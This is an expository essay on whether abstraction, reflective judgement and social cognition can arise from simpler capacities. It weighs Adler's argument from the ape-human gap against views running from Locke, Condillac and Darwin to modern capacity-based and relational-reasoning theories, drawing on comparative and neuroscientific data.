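# Can complex mental faculties arise from simpler ones? The argument from the gap between apes and humans

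## The question and the argument from apes

Philosophers, psychologists and evolutionary biologists all ask whether complex mental faculties can arise from simpler ones. Empiricist philosophers and evolutionists have mostly answered yes. They hold that the abilities to think abstractly, weigh one's own reasons and understand other minds grew out of abilities to sense, move and learn that humans share with many animals. Their opponents reply that combining or enlarging these simpler abilities cannot produce the higher ones, and they point to apes, which have the simpler abilities but seem to lack the others.

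A laboratory task called relational matching illustrates the contrast between apes and humans. An experimenter shows a four-year-old a card with two identical shapes and asks which of two other cards is more like it. One has another pair of identical shapes, and the other has two different shapes. The correct card shares only the relation between the shapes with the sample, not the shapes themselves or their colours, so the child has to abstract away from the individual items (Kroupin, 2022). *The Role of Language in Forming the Concepts Same and Different* (Shivaram, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that four-year-olds chose correctly between 66 and 72 per cent of the time without training or feedback, where guessing would give 50 per cent. In other laboratories, children of that age have failed. The psychologist David Premack, who devised the task, also gave it to chimpanzees. *Learning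 same and different relations* (Gentner, Shao and colleagues, 2021) recounts that four chimpanzees who had grown up among people without learning any symbols were still guessing after 15 sessions of 12 trials, despite being corrected throughout. Poor eyesight or slow learning is an unlikely explanation, since even pigeons and honeybees can learn to match one object to an identical one.

A *faculty* is a general mental power, such as perceiving, remembering or judging. The term classifies mental activities but does not explain them or imply that each faculty has a separate organ in the brain. A *simple capacity* is an ability to sense, move or learn by association that humans share with many animals. *Combination* means joining capacities so that the output of one feeds or controls another. For example, an animal that has learned to link a sound with food starts searching when it hears the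 sound. *Development* means the growth of a capacity over one life or many generations.

The dispute concerns three faculties. *Abstraction* is grasping a property or relation apart from particular examples of it, which relational matching requires. *Reflective judgement* is assessing one's own reasons for a belief or action and revising it accordingly, as when a man notices that he believes a rumour only because it flatters him, and stops believing it. *Social cognition* is understanding what others see, want, know and believe.

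### The objection in four premises

1. Simple capacities respond to particular things that are present.
2. Combining simple capacities gives only more elaborate responses of the same sort.
3. Abstraction, reflective judgement and social cognition are of another sort.
4. Apes have the simple capacities in nearly human form and lack the three faculties.

Therefore combination and development do not suffice to produce the faculties.

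The American philosopher Mortimer Adler argued along these lines in a 1967 book and returned to the subject some twenty years later in a text since reissued as *Intellect* (Adler, 2020). He grants that animals perceive, feel anger and fear, and generalise. An animal that has found its food on square mats, for instance, will go to squares of other sizes and colours. Adler calls this perceptual abstraction and thinks it stops working when the squares are out of sight. A concept, by contrast, lets its owner understand a kind of thing when no instance is present, or when nobody could ever perceive one. In Adler's example, a child who asks what a kindergarten is and hears that children play and learn there can use the word before going to one. Adler says no chimpanzee has ever learned a symbol by description in this way.

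The same point applies to the other two faculties, because nobody can see or touch a reason or someone else's belief. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, class mental states with hypothetical physical forces as unobservable causes that only humans reason about. Premise 3 therefore rests on one idea, that each faculty deals with something the senses cannot detect.

Premise 1 is weaker than it looks. Adler writes that other animals live entirely in the present, but he also allows them some rudimentary memory and imagination, and a remembered object is not a present one. His 1967 book also defined perceptual abstraction as a disposition to respond to a stimulus, and the philosopher Judith Economos (1968), in *Identity and "The Difference"*, wondered how an animal could exercise such a disposition when the stimulus was absent. If a simple capacity is defined as one that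 needs its object to be present, premise 1 is true by definition, and no observation of animals counts for or against it.

The argument depends mainly on premise 2. Adler argued that concepts are universal, since the thought of a triangle covers every triangle, but that whatever exists in matter is some particular thing. He concluded that no brain activity can be a concept, however the brain arranges its parts. Economos answered that people already use particular things to deal with universals. A speaker utters one token of a word, a sound at a time and place, although the word itself is a type with no location. A brain could likewise use a particular physical state to think of triangles in general. That reply seems right, so premise 2 needs another defence.

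Economos reports that Adler also said a machine able to converse in ordinary language as plausibly as a person would count against him, and that he would then have to go back through his reasoning to find the error. Language models now hold such conversations, which is strong evidence against the claim that no material arrangement could. But premise 2 is a narrower claim about what simple capacities yield when something joins them, and a talking machine is relevant to it only if the machine's abilities came from joining such capacities.

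### A claim about possibility and a claim about apes

Premises 1 to 3 concern what is possible in principle. If they are true, no creature, whatever its brain, could acquire the complex faculties by combining simpler ones, and testing a chimpanzee would be irrelevant. Premise 4 instead supports the conclusion with an observation, that apes have all the simpler faculties but have not developed the complex ones. This argument assumes that ape minds already contain every combination, and every amount of capacity, that would make a difference.

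That assumption may well be false even if apes lack the faculties completely. Simple capacities might produce them if combined in a way that never arose in apes, or in the same way but with more memory. Someone who had only seen water at temperatures below freezing would have no grounds for saying that it cannot flow. Wasserman (2008), a psychologist who works on animal learning, similarly argued that nobody yet knows which experiences lead up to relational thought in children, and that animals that had those experiences might get further than they have so far. In all these cases, premise 4 would still be true but the claim about possibility would be false.

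Conversely, suppose apes turn out to abstract, weigh their reasons and understand beliefs. A defender of premises 1 to 3 would lose his favourite evidence, but he could keep all three premises. He could say that apes too must have something beyond the simple capacities, and draw the line further down the family tree.

The two halves of premise 4 hold up differently. In *Sensitivity to Relational Similarity and Object Similarity in Apes and Children* (2016), Christie, Gentner and colleagues gave apes and three-year-olds the same search game. The player watched someone hide a reward on one of three levels of a box, then had to look on the corresponding level of a second box. Chimpanzees and bonobos remembered the original hiding place about as well as the children did. In the second box, they searched correctly 45 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the children and 33 per cent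 expected by chance. Other apes of the same species managed only 24 per cent when an arbitrary rule linked the levels. Only six apes played each version, so the figures are rough. They fit the claim that apes have memory in nearly human form. They also suggest that apes have less ability to match relations than children do, rather than none.

### Difference in degree and difference in kind

Two things differ in degree when both have a property and one has more of it. Adler's example is two airfield runways of different lengths. Two things differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as vertebrates have backbones and invertebrates do not. A difference in kind need not be dramatic, since, as Economos remarked, a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one.

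What matters for the argument is where a difference in kind comes from, and here Adler draws a further line. Ice, water and steam behave as differently as one could wish: people walk on the first, swim in the second and inhale the third. Yet the molecules are the same and only their motion varies, so Adler counts the difference as superficial. Economos gives the exact form. Let *Q* be the property that *x* has and *y* lacks, such as flowing, and let *P* be some graded property, such as molecular motion. The difference in *Q* is superficial if there is a threshold θ such that

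*P*(*x*) > θ > *P*(*y*)

and this fact explains why *x* has *Q* and *y* does not. When no threshold in any graded property explains it, the difference is radical.

Adler acknowledged that even if only humans have conceptual thought, the difference might still be superficial, because human brains might simply have passed some threshold of size or complexity. Listing things that apes cannot do will not settle whether the difference is superficial or radical. He also admitted that he could not think of a clear case of a radical difference elsewhere in nature, and that the human one, if real, would be the only breach in nature's continuity.

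### Weak and strong emergence

Emergence usually means that a whole has properties its parts lack. In *weak emergence*, the new properties follow from the parts and their arrangement, though they may be hard to foresee. For example, Futility Closet's *Traffic Waves* (2015) describes how the physicist Yuki Sugiyama spaced 22 drivers around a 230-metre ring and asked them to keep to a steady 30 kilometres an hour. Within a couple of laps somebody braked, the driver behind braked a little harder, and a jam formed that moved backwards around the track while every car in it drove forwards. In principle, anyone who knew the spacing and how drivers react could have predicted this.

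In *strong emergence*, the new properties do not follow from the parts, even in principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* quotes the standard formulation, by the philosopher C. D. Broad. He held that complete knowledge of the parts, in isolation or in other wholes, would not let anyone deduce what this whole is like. The parts still fix the outcome, and the same arrangement always produces the same property, but the link is a brute law of nature that people can discover only by observation. Closer To Truth's *Broad's Emergent Mind and Psychic Psi Factors* retells Broad's example of the smell of ammonia. An archangel with unlimited mathematical powers and a perfect view of the molecules could work out ammonia's structure but not its smell.

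Premise 2 rules out both weak and strong emergence for the three faculties, but an empiricist needs only the weak kind. If abstraction emerged strongly, it would appear whenever a brain reached a certain organisation, so premise 2 would be false, but nobody could explain abstraction in terms of sensing and learning. Economos saw that calling a difference radical, as Adler uses the word, also means asserting strong emergence of the sort Broad described.

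Broad's example of ammonia also bears on a related question, whether matter can give rise to conscious experience. Answering that question does not necessarily settle whether complex mental faculties can arise from simpler ones. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, holds that experience is the only clear case of strong emergence, while Adler thought that neurology could account for sensation but not for concepts.

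### What each view accepts and denies

Four views compete over the argument, and they part at different premises.

The oldest evolutionary view is that minds evolved gradually. People who hold this view deny premise 3, and they doubt the second half of premise 4 because they expect to find the beginnings of every faculty in apes. They can still think the gap between apes and humans is large. Penn points out in *why are we so odd?* that Darwin thought it was immense.

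Penn and colleagues argue that humans gained a new mental power. They accept premise 4 almost entirely, writing of "compelling evidence of an absence" in animals. They also accept premise 2, but only for the old, shared capacities. They hold that evolution leaves no unbridgeable gaps, so they reject the suggestion that it could not have supplied the missing piece. They describe the human advantage as a difference in the degree to which a brain approximates a system for building and handling structured symbols. By Adler's standard, that difference is superficial, however wide its effects. Adler also believed in a new power, but he thought that no bodily organ exercises it.

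Those who attribute the gap to language and culture can accept premise 4 for apes as they normally grow up, but they deny premise 2 once the mix includes symbols and teaching. Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy, whom Penn and colleagues quote as opponents, thought that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would end up with cognitive skills not very different from those of other great apes. Christie and Gentner (2014) note a result consistent with this view: some chimpanzees have passed relational matching in as few as 32 trials, though only after training with symbols.

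The other three views all treat reason as an addition to an animal mind that otherwise stays the same, which is the *additive view*. The remaining view, the *transformative view*, holds that reason changes what perceiving and desiring are, so a human who sees a ripe fruit is already doing something different from what an ape does. Its defenders accept premise 3 but deny the first half of premise 4. They say that humans and apes do not have the same simple capacities to begin with, so nobody can find out what reason is by asking what to add to an ape.

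## The view that minds grew by degrees

Philosophers tried to explain complex faculties in terms of simpler ones long before there was a theory of evolution. John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) starts from the claim that nobody is born with ideas. Simple ideas, such as white, cold or hard, reach the mind through the senses or through awareness of its own workings. The mind cannot create simple ideas and can only work on those it has. It can combine several, as when a dull whitish colour and a certain weight, hardness and ductility make up the idea of lead. It can compare two ideas without merging them, which gives ideas of relations such as larger and older. It can also separate an idea from everything that came with it, as when it forms the general idea of whiteness from the colour seen in milk yesterday and in snow today.

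Locke did not derive these operations from anything simpler. He also wrote that the last of them, the power of abstracting, "is not at all in" animals. His account therefore explains how people get complex ideas but not why apes, with much the same senses, fail to get them.

### Condillac's statue

The French philosopher Étienne Bonnot de Condillac tried to derive the mind's operations as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Étienne Bonnot de Condillac*, he aimed to prove that people could acquire every human ability from a rich enough array of sensations alone. In the *Traité des sensations* (Condillac, 1984), first published in 1754, he imagines a statue that is organised internally like a human being but has no ideas, and whose marble surface blocks its senses. He then opens the senses one at a time, beginning with smell because it seems to contribute least to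 knowledge. When the statue smells a rose, it knows of nothing else, so as far as it can tell, it is the smell.

This first smell takes up the statue's whole capacity to feel, and Condillac calls this state attention. The smell is pleasant or unpleasant, but the statue cannot yet want it to stop or go on, because it has no idea that things could be otherwise. Once the rose is gone, an impression lingers, and it is stronger if the attention was livelier. Condillac calls this impression memory, and he considers it just another way of feeling.

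Suppose the statue has smelled a rose and a carnation several times and smells a rose again. The present smell takes up part of its capacity to feel, and the remembered smells of both flowers take up the rest. Condillac holds that comparing is only attending to two ideas at once, so the statue is already comparing. He adds that it is also judging, because judging is noticing a relation between two ideas, and the statue cannot attend to the rose and the carnation together without noticing that they differ, or to the present and the remembered rose without noticing that they are the same.

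Condillac's statue needs nothing more to feel desire. When it remembers feeling better, it compares the two states and wants the earlier one back. Because many different smells please it, it also learns to think of pleasantness apart from any of them, which is a modest kind of abstraction. It has no general idea of violets, however, since it does not know that there are flowers. Condillac estimates that the statue can distinctly grasp one, two or three of its past states without help. Four requires a trick, such as grouping them as two and two, and the statue grasps larger numbers only vaguely until somebody invents signs for them.

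The weakest step in Condillac's argument is from comparison to judgement. Having two smells in mind at once is not obviously the same as noticing that they differ, and Condillac asserts without argument that the first leads to the second. The psychologist William James later made a similar point about time, that having feelings one after another does not in itself give us a feeling of succession. Condillac also justifies giving the statue a memory by saying that its insides are like ours, so he is starting from a human brain with its senses closed. To find out what an ape's brain lacks, one would have to ask what that human brain contributes.

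Even if every step is sound, the statue has only reached the level of a pigeon or a honeybee that matches one object to an identical one. Relational matching requires comparing one judgement of sameness with another. Condillac's account allows this, since a judgement could itself be one of the two ideas that the statue compares. But two pairs of shapes make four things to keep in mind, and Condillac thought that unaided memory could hold no more than three.

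Condillac knew that animals posed a problem. A note in the preface raises the objection that beasts have sensations yet lack our faculties, and answers that their sense of touch is less perfect. He then argues that God would not wisely tie a mind capable of all knowledge to a body that could never draw it out, so animal souls must be of an essentially different order. This concedes a great deal to the other side, and the appeal to touch does little to explain apes, which have sensitive fingers. He gave a better answer a year later in his *Treatise of Animals*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it credits animals with comparing and reflecting, and attributes their limits to having fewer needs and fewer ways to multiply and combine ideas.

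### Darwin and Romanes

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin sets out to show that humans and the higher mammals do not differ fundamentally in their mental faculties. He gives examples of curiosity, imitation, attention, memory, imagination and reason in animals. One comes from the naturalist Johann Rengger, who gave monkeys in Paraguay lumps of sugar wrapped in paper and sometimes put a live wasp in with the sugar. After a single sting, a monkey would hold the packet to its ear and listen before opening it.

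Darwin admitted that the difference between the lowest human mind and the highest animal one is immense. An ape might plan to rob a garden or crack nuts with a stone, he wrote, but it could not shape a stone into a tool, let alone do metaphysics or mathematics. He still maintained that the difference is one of degree. The mental gap between a lamprey and an ape, he argued, is wider than the one between an ape and a human, and countless intermediate animals fill it. Infants also acquire mental faculties gradually, and nobody can say at what age a child begins to abstract or to be aware of itself.

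The comparison with lampreys is less helpful than it looks, since the interval between apes and humans could be short and still contain something new. Elsewhere in the book, Darwin makes the better point that breaks between living species depend on how many related forms have died out. All the creatures between the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees and the people alive today are extinct, so we would expect a wide gap between living apes and humans even if every step had been small. Infants show that a child can reach abstraction without a visible jump, but the child is growing a human brain, so this does not show that human faculties are only more of what an ape has.

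Darwin also suggested that even if abstraction and self-consciousness turn out to be unique to humans, they may be incidental results of other advanced faculties, which themselves came mainly from the long use of language. In Adler's terms, the difference would then be superficial, however large.

George Romanes, a younger friend of Darwin's, tried to supply the missing stages. *Mental Evolution in Animals* (1883) includes a chart ranking animals by mental development and matching the levels to the ages of human infants. Dogs and apes are at the level of a child of fifteen months. *Mental Evolution in Man* (1888) describes the stages between perceiving a thing and having a concept of it. Repeated perceptions first blend automatically into what Romanes called a recept. Water birds land differently on ground or ice than on water, so they must have one recept for solids and another for fluids.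 A young child also names its recepts, but it has a true concept only when it can think about the name and what it stands for.

This was more specific than anything in Darwin, but much of Romanes's evidence consisted of anecdotes about clever pets. The psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan showed how easily such anecdotes mislead. A visitor who saw his terrier lift the latch of the garden gate might have thought it understood latches, but Morgan had watched the dog discover the trick by accident and take weeks to perfect it. Romanes also leaves the crucial step unexplained, since he describes what a mind can do before and after it has names but not why apes do not start naming things.

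### More capacity without a new mechanism

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) give the fullest modern version of the gradual view in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*. They argue that humans inherit the same kinds of mental machinery as other primates but have far more capacity to run it. Information capacity is the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between systems such as memory, attention and learning. On their view, evolution increased this capacity across the whole human mind, which made language, mathematics, complex tools and the understanding of other people's beliefs learnable. They think apes do not start naming things in earnest because they can neither learn enough names nor hold enough of them in mind together.

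Cantlon and Piantadosi argue against what they call silver bullet theories, which trace human uniqueness to one special adaptation, such as grammar or reasoning about minds. An adaptation for grammar would not explain why people are also better at making tools. Each theory also relies on a different key ability, so they cannot all be right. One response is that humans evolved many separate adaptations, a position for which Cantlon and Piantadosi cite Laland and Seed (2021), *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*. They object that anyone who adds a new adaptation for each new ability can explain any result but cannot predict one.

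They also object that any test of a special ability depends on learning, attention and memory as well. If chimpanzees are worse than humans at all three, a chimpanzee that fails a test of analogy may understand analogies badly or may simply have lost track of the pieces. To show that apes lack a particular faculty, experimenters first have to rule out these general weaknesses as the reason for the failure, and mostly they have not done so.

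The theory makes three predictions:

1. Other species will have some success on tasks that people have thought uniquely human.
2. Species will differ measurably on basic tests of learning and memory that have nothing to do with any special human skill.
3. Modest increases in capacity will sometimes produce abilities of a new kind.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the third with an animal that cannot remember four items and so could never recognise the pattern ABAB. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Cantlon says "We think Darwin was right" about differences of degree, and adds that these lead to differences in kind.

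### Learning and memory across species

The second prediction is the easiest to put numbers on. In an oddity task, an animal faces three wooden objects, two of them alike, and finds food by tipping over the odd one. Strong and Hedges (1966), in *Comparative studies in simple oddity learning*, gave this problem to cats, raccoons, monkeys and chimpanzees. The cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800 trials. The monkeys and chimpanzees were doing better than chance by 1,152, and the chimpanzees reached 90 per cent accuracy after about 2,208 trials and the monkeys after 3,508. Children of three to five, in a related study, needed 203 trials on average, and six-year-olds needed 96. The younger children thus took about an eleventh as many trials as the chimpanzees. (Cantlon and Piantadosi write a fifth, which does not fit their own figures.)

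Other learning tasks show a similar order. In one, an animal chooses between two objects, learns which hides food, then gets a new pair. An animal that has grasped the general strategy solves each new pair faster than the last. Apes learn this strategy sooner than Old World monkeys such as macaques, which do better than prosimians, the group that includes lemurs. Children need far fewer trials than apes.

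Cantlon and Piantadosi also collect comparisons of memory, including these:

| Test | Humans | Other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Trials needed to tell sequences apart with 90% accuracy | 30 | 400 (macaques) |
| Longest sequence of locations repeated reliably above chance | 6 | 4 (baboons) |
| Cards tracked in a game of finding matching pairs | 12 | fewer than 4 (chimpanzees and macaques) |
| New pictures learned | 2,500 in five hours | 3,500 to 5,000 in three to five years (baboons); 1,000 in 700 sessions (pigeons) |

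Memories also last longer in some species than in others. Experimenters showed pigeons, monkeys and people a series of pictures, then tested whether they could tell if another picture had been in the series. The pigeons' memories faded about three times as fast as the monkeys', and the monkeys' about three times as fast as people's. The results followed the same pattern in all three species, which remembered the first and last pictures best. We would expect this if they share one kind of memory and differ in how much of it they have.

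Chimpanzees have had one famous success, in a task where numerals flash on a touchscreen for a fraction of a second and the player has to press the places where they appeared, in ascending numerical order. With five numerals, chimpanzees that had practised four times a week for a year generally scored within the human range. Even with that practice, they got 65 per cent right with six numerals, while people got 80.

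Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, who assembled 108 experiments on 14 species in 2017, suspected a divide between humans and other animals. They proposed that animals keep only fading traces of recent events, whereas humans store the order of those events. A large difference in scores on sequence tests fits that idea as well as it fits a difference in capacity.

### What the trial counts measure

Thomas (1980), in *Evolution of Intelligence*, warned that quantitative comparisons between species inevitably mix intellectual abilities with other abilities. An animal might need more trials to learn a task because it sees the objects poorly, handles them clumsily or is not hungry.

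The number of trials a species needs to learn an oddity task depends heavily on the procedure. Thomas and Frost (1983) describe an experiment with a different version of the task, in which apes needed only 530 to 640 trials and monkeys 940 to 2,060. The apes needed about a quarter as many trials as the chimpanzees in Strong and Hedges' experiment, although this version was supposed to be harder. Strong and Hedges also cite reports of cats solving oddity problems, although their own cats never did.

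Differences in upbringing also complicate the comparison with children. Strong and Hedges's chimpanzees seem to have come from a laboratory at Holloman Air Force Base, which kept chimpanzees for the American space programme and which the paper thanks. A four-year-old has spent years playing sorting games with adults and has probably been asked many times which thing is different. Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that children learn oddity even faster when instructed, and they attribute the human advantage partly to instruction. In *Children's Performance on "Animal Tests" of Oddity*, Overman, Bachevalier and colleagues (1996) made the comparison fairer by testing children from 16 months old with wordless procedures designed for monkeys, but they could not remove the effects of what the children had learned at home.

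Instruction cannot explain why apes did better than monkeys on both versions of the oddity task, though, since nobody explained the task to either. To check whether an animal is trying, Cantlon and Piantadosi recommend looking at where its learning curve levels off, because an animal that knows the rule but is bored will keep making occasional mistakes however long it is trained. Species therefore do seem to differ in learning, but the size of the human advantage is uncertain, and the ratio of eleven to one is weak evidence for it.

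Another problem is that oddity may not be a basic task, because an object is odd only in relation to the other two. If apes are poor at understanding relations, as Penn and colleagues maintain, they will be slow to learn oddity for that reason, whatever their general capacity. Recognising single pictures is better evidence for the theory because it requires no grasp of relations, and people are far ahead of baboons at this too.

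### Is the human brain an enlarged primate brain?

A human brain weighs roughly three times as much as a chimpanzee's. However, weight is a poor guide to the number of neurons, because some groups of animals pack them much more tightly than others. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found a way to estimate the number by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension and counting the cell nuclei in samples. In 2009 she and her colleagues estimated that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer most involved in perception, planning and language. That total is about what one would expect of a primate with a brain of this size. A rodent with as many neurons would need a brain of around 35 kilograms. Among other great apes, she estimates that the cortex has about six billion neurons in chimpanzees and about nine billion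 in gorillas and orangutans.

These counts fit the gradual view, since they suggest that the human brain evolved by an extension of the primate plan. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe a simple way this could happen. The number of neurons in the cortex depends on how long the embryo produces them, and human embryos do so for longer than those of other primates. A small genetic change in timing could therefore enlarge the whole cortex at once. Their description of the outcome as greater neural density is slightly inaccurate, because humans have more neurons in a bigger cortex but do not pack them more tightly than other primates do.

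Neuron counts also help explain why some birds are so clever. Ravens and other members of the crow family rival monkeys on many tasks with brains the size of a walnut. In 2016 Olkowicz and colleagues found that a raven's forebrain holds about 1.2 billion neurons, roughly as many as a capuchin monkey's cortex. Elephants fit this explanation too, because although they have about three times as many neurons as humans, nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. The long-finned pilot whale is harder to explain. Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that its neocortex contains about 37 billion neurons, more than twice the human number. Either pilot whales have mental abilities that nobody has discovered, or the number of cortical neurons does not by itself determine a mind's capacity.

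Researchers still dispute whether every part of the cortex grew in proportion. The region most often proposed as an exception is the prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead and is involved in planning and self-control. Gabi and colleagues reported in 2016 that it holds about 8 per cent of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. Two years later, Donahue and colleagues measured volumes from brain scans and found that its share of grey matter is up to 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees. For the white matter beneath it, which carries connections to other regions, the figure was 1.7. The two results are compatible if the human prefrontal cortex has the usual primate share of neurons but more wiring. That would fit a theory about passing information between systems, but it would also mean that the brain did not simply grow evenly.

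Recent studies of single cells also give mixed evidence. In 2023 Jorstad and colleagues compared one region of the cortex in humans, chimpanzees, gorillas, macaques and marmosets, and found almost the same types of cell in all of them. But the activity of several hundred genes differed between humans and the other apes, and many of these genes affect the connections between neurons. In 2025 Starr and Fraser reported that gene activity in one of the most common types of neuron in the outer cortex had changed unusually fast in the human line. So the human brain is an enlarged primate brain in its cell types and neuron numbers, but its cells have changed too. Nobody yet knows whether those changes only let the brain do more of the same kind of processing, or let it do something different.

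### Could anything refute the theory?

If capacity means whatever apes turn out to lack, the theory can explain any failure and can't be proved wrong. The definition raises this worry because it covers both how much information a mind stores and how fast it moves that information, and a mind could have more of one without more of the other. Cantlon and Piantadosi admit that capacity is difficult to measure directly. They also allow it to vary with the material, so an animal might have more capacity for objects than for social events.

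If species differed in a single general quantity, they should rank in much the same order on every test, but some results do not fit. Lemurs quickly learn which of two objects to choose, but are slow to adjust when the experimenter reverses the rule. Many songbirds have superb memories for sequences like those in their own songs. Chimpanzees do well at remembering flashed numerals but badly at finding matching pairs of cards. The theory can explain each case if a species has a separate capacity for each kind of material, but it then starts to look like the collection of separate abilities that its authors reject.

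This view makes risky predictions as long as researchers measure capacity on one task and use it to predict performance on another. For example, it predicts that people whose memory is overloaded will reason more like apes. There is some support for this. Adults who have to remember other material while solving analogies shift from matching relations to matching objects that look alike.

The opposite result would be apes that match children in capacity but still do worse on relations. The search game run by Christie and colleagues comes close, since the apes matched three-year-olds on memory but not on relations. But remembering one location takes very little memory, so the apes may have run out of capacity only when they had to relate two boxes with three levels each. A fairer test would first match apes and children on how long a sequence they can repeat, then give both the same training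 on relations. If the apes still lagged well behind, greater capacity would not fully explain the children's advantage.

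## The view that humans gained a new mental power

If apes with as much memory as a child still did worse than the child on relations, the natural explanation would be that human minds have something that ape minds lack. Several of Darwin's contemporaries believed this, though they disagreed about what the extra thing was and how humans acquired it.

### Wallace, Müller and Mivart

In *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870), Alfred Russel Wallace argued that natural selection, which he had discovered independently of Darwin, could not have produced the human brain. Selection preserves only what is useful at the time and cannot prepare a species for later needs. Wallace compared average brain sizes on a common scale, with apes at 10, "savages" at 26 and "civilised" people at 32. He believed that hunting peoples needed hardly more thought than animals do and had no use for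 geometry or the idea of infinity. He therefore thought a brain slightly bigger than a gorilla's would have been enough for them. He concluded that a superior intelligence had guided human evolution, much as breeders produced the dray horse.

Wallace's premise about hunting peoples was false. A tracker works out from a few faint prints which animal passed, how long ago and where it was heading. An ability that evolved for such work could later prove useful for geometry. But Wallace was right that people everywhere have much the same latent abilities, so whatever makes mathematics possible must have evolved before anyone did mathematics.

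Friedrich Max Müller, a scholar of languages at Oxford, thought that language was the barrier between animals and humans. In his view, words express general ideas, which animals do not have, so speech could not have developed from animal cries. The Darwin Correspondence Project's *Language* quotes an 1875 letter in which Müller asked naturalists to leave the question open until somebody found at least the potential for language in an animal. Darwin had told him two years earlier that anyone convinced that humans descended from a lower animal is almost forced to believe that speech came from inarticulate cries, and is therefore hardly a fair judge.

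The zoologist St George Mivart argued in *On the Genesis of the Species* (1871) that the barrier was reason. He held that natural laws had formed the human body, as they had formed other animals, but that God creates every rational soul directly. T. H. Huxley pointed out in *Mr. Darwin's Critics* (1871) that Mivart had less faith in natural selection than Wallace but was more of an evolutionist, since Wallace invoked an intelligent agent to explain even the body. Only Mivart excluded the rational mind from evolution altogether. Wallace thought that it had evolved under guidance, and Müller denied that it had developed from an animal mind but offered Darwin no other account.

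### Relations and roles

In the fullest modern version of the view, Penn and colleagues argue that only humans can reason about relations between relations, and that this ability evolved in the ordinary way, without a guiding intelligence.

Penn and colleagues begin with what they call first-order perceptual relations, which hold between things an animal can sense. One ball may be bigger than another, a nut may lie under a cup, or one baboon may threaten another. The researchers think animals are very good at these. Scrub-jays, for example, remember what food they hid, where and when, and which other bird was watching.

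A higher-order relation is a relation between relations, and grasping one usually requires understanding roles. A role is a position in a relation, considered apart from whoever or whatever fills it. "John loves Mary" has the roles of lover and beloved, which stay the same if Mary loves John instead. Lovers do not look alike, and neither do tools, so nobody could learn these categories just by noticing shared features.

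Suppose an adult asks a child to complete "bird is to nest as dog is to what?" On this account, the child goes through something like the following steps:

1. She thinks of a relation between the first two things, lives-in(bird, nest). The bird has the role of occupant and the nest has the role of home.
2. She keeps the relation and its roles but drops the bird and the nest, which leaves lives-in(occupant, home).
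3. She makes the dog the occupant, looks for its home and arrives at the doghouse.
4. She can now see that the same relation holds twice: same[lives-in(bird, nest), lives-in(dog, doghouse)].

The last line is a higher-order relation because it relates other relations. In 1990 the psychologists Usha Goswami and Ann Brown gave young children this problem with a choice of pictures that included a doghouse, a bone and a second dog. Children would pick the bone if they went by association, or the second dog if they went by appearance. Children as young as four mostly chose the doghouse, which looks nothing like a nest.

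Penn and colleagues argue that relational matching is less demanding. The two shapes in the pair AA have interchangeable roles, so an animal could match AA with BB just by judging how varied each pair looks.

### The relational reinterpretation hypothesis

Penn and colleagues describe the human advantage by comparison with a *physical symbol system*, an idea that comes from the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Such a system stores separate symbols, joins them into structured expressions and applies rules to the structure, whatever the symbols stand for. A computer that derives *a* > *c* from *a* > *b* and *b* > *c* need not know whether the letters stand for heights or prices. No brain works exactly like this, but Penn and colleagues think that human brains come much closer than others do:

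| Feature of a symbol system | Other animals | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Separate memories that last after the thing has gone | Yes | Yes |
| Complex thoughts built from reusable parts | Yes, about things they can perceive | Yes |
| Roles kept apart from whatever fills them | No evidence | Yes |
| Relations that can themselves be related | No evidence | Yes |
| Rules that apply to any subject matter | No evidence | Yes, imperfectly |

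The *relational reinterpretation hypothesis* is that humans have an additional system that takes what the older systems perceive and recasts it in terms of roles and higher-order relations. An ape that sees a rival look at a hidden nut and later fetch it could learn from such experiences that individuals tend to go where they have looked. A human can also interpret the scene as one in which the rival knows something, and then see what it has in common with overhearing a secret or reading a map. Similarly, a human can treat a falling apple and an orbiting moon as two effects of one force.

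Penn and colleagues think that the older systems keep working beneath the new one. In their view, language, social cognition and causal reasoning each need further adaptations of their own, but none of them could develop fully without the new system.

To show how a brain might acquire such a system, Penn and colleagues use LISA, a computer model of analogy by John Hummel and Holyoak. LISA's long-term memory can have one unit for bird-as-occupant and another for dog-as-occupant. These separate units are enough for remembering facts, but they don't show that the two animals share a role. LISA therefore uses timing when it reasons. The units for "bird" and "occupant" fire together, and those for "nest" and "home" fire together a moment later. The same "occupant" unit can also fire with "dog", so the role stays the same whichever animal fills it. This timing mechanism works on top of the simpler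 memory, and Penn and colleagues suggest that evolution similarly added a new mechanism to an older brain. If LISA is accurate, the difference between human and ape brains should lie mainly in synchronised activity in the prefrontal cortex.

Penn and colleagues also thought it unlikely that a larger brain alone would have learned to handle roles, because it had been so hard to get neural networks to do so. This was a reasonable inference in 2008, but in 2023 Taylor Webb, Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3, a language model that nobody had designed to bind roles to their fillers, matched or beat university students on most of the analogy problems they tested. GPT-3 had learned from a vast amount of human writing, so its success does not show that a bigger ape brain would have worked out analogies unaided. But the difficulties of earlier networks are no longer a good reason to think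 that it could not.

### Why not language or culture?

Penn and colleagues accept that words help children to notice relations, but they give several reasons for thinking that language does not fully explain why humans can reason about them.

Brain damage left one man unable to produce or understand sentences. He had lost words such as "belief" and "want", yet he still looked after the family finances and passed tests of causal reasoning and of understanding other minds. Conversely, some people with dementia of the frontal lobes speak almost normally but struggle to combine relations between shapes. Deaf children whom nobody has taught to sign have invented gestural languages with structured sentences. Researchers have taught symbols to apes, dolphins and parrots for decades, but none of these animals has mastered grammar.

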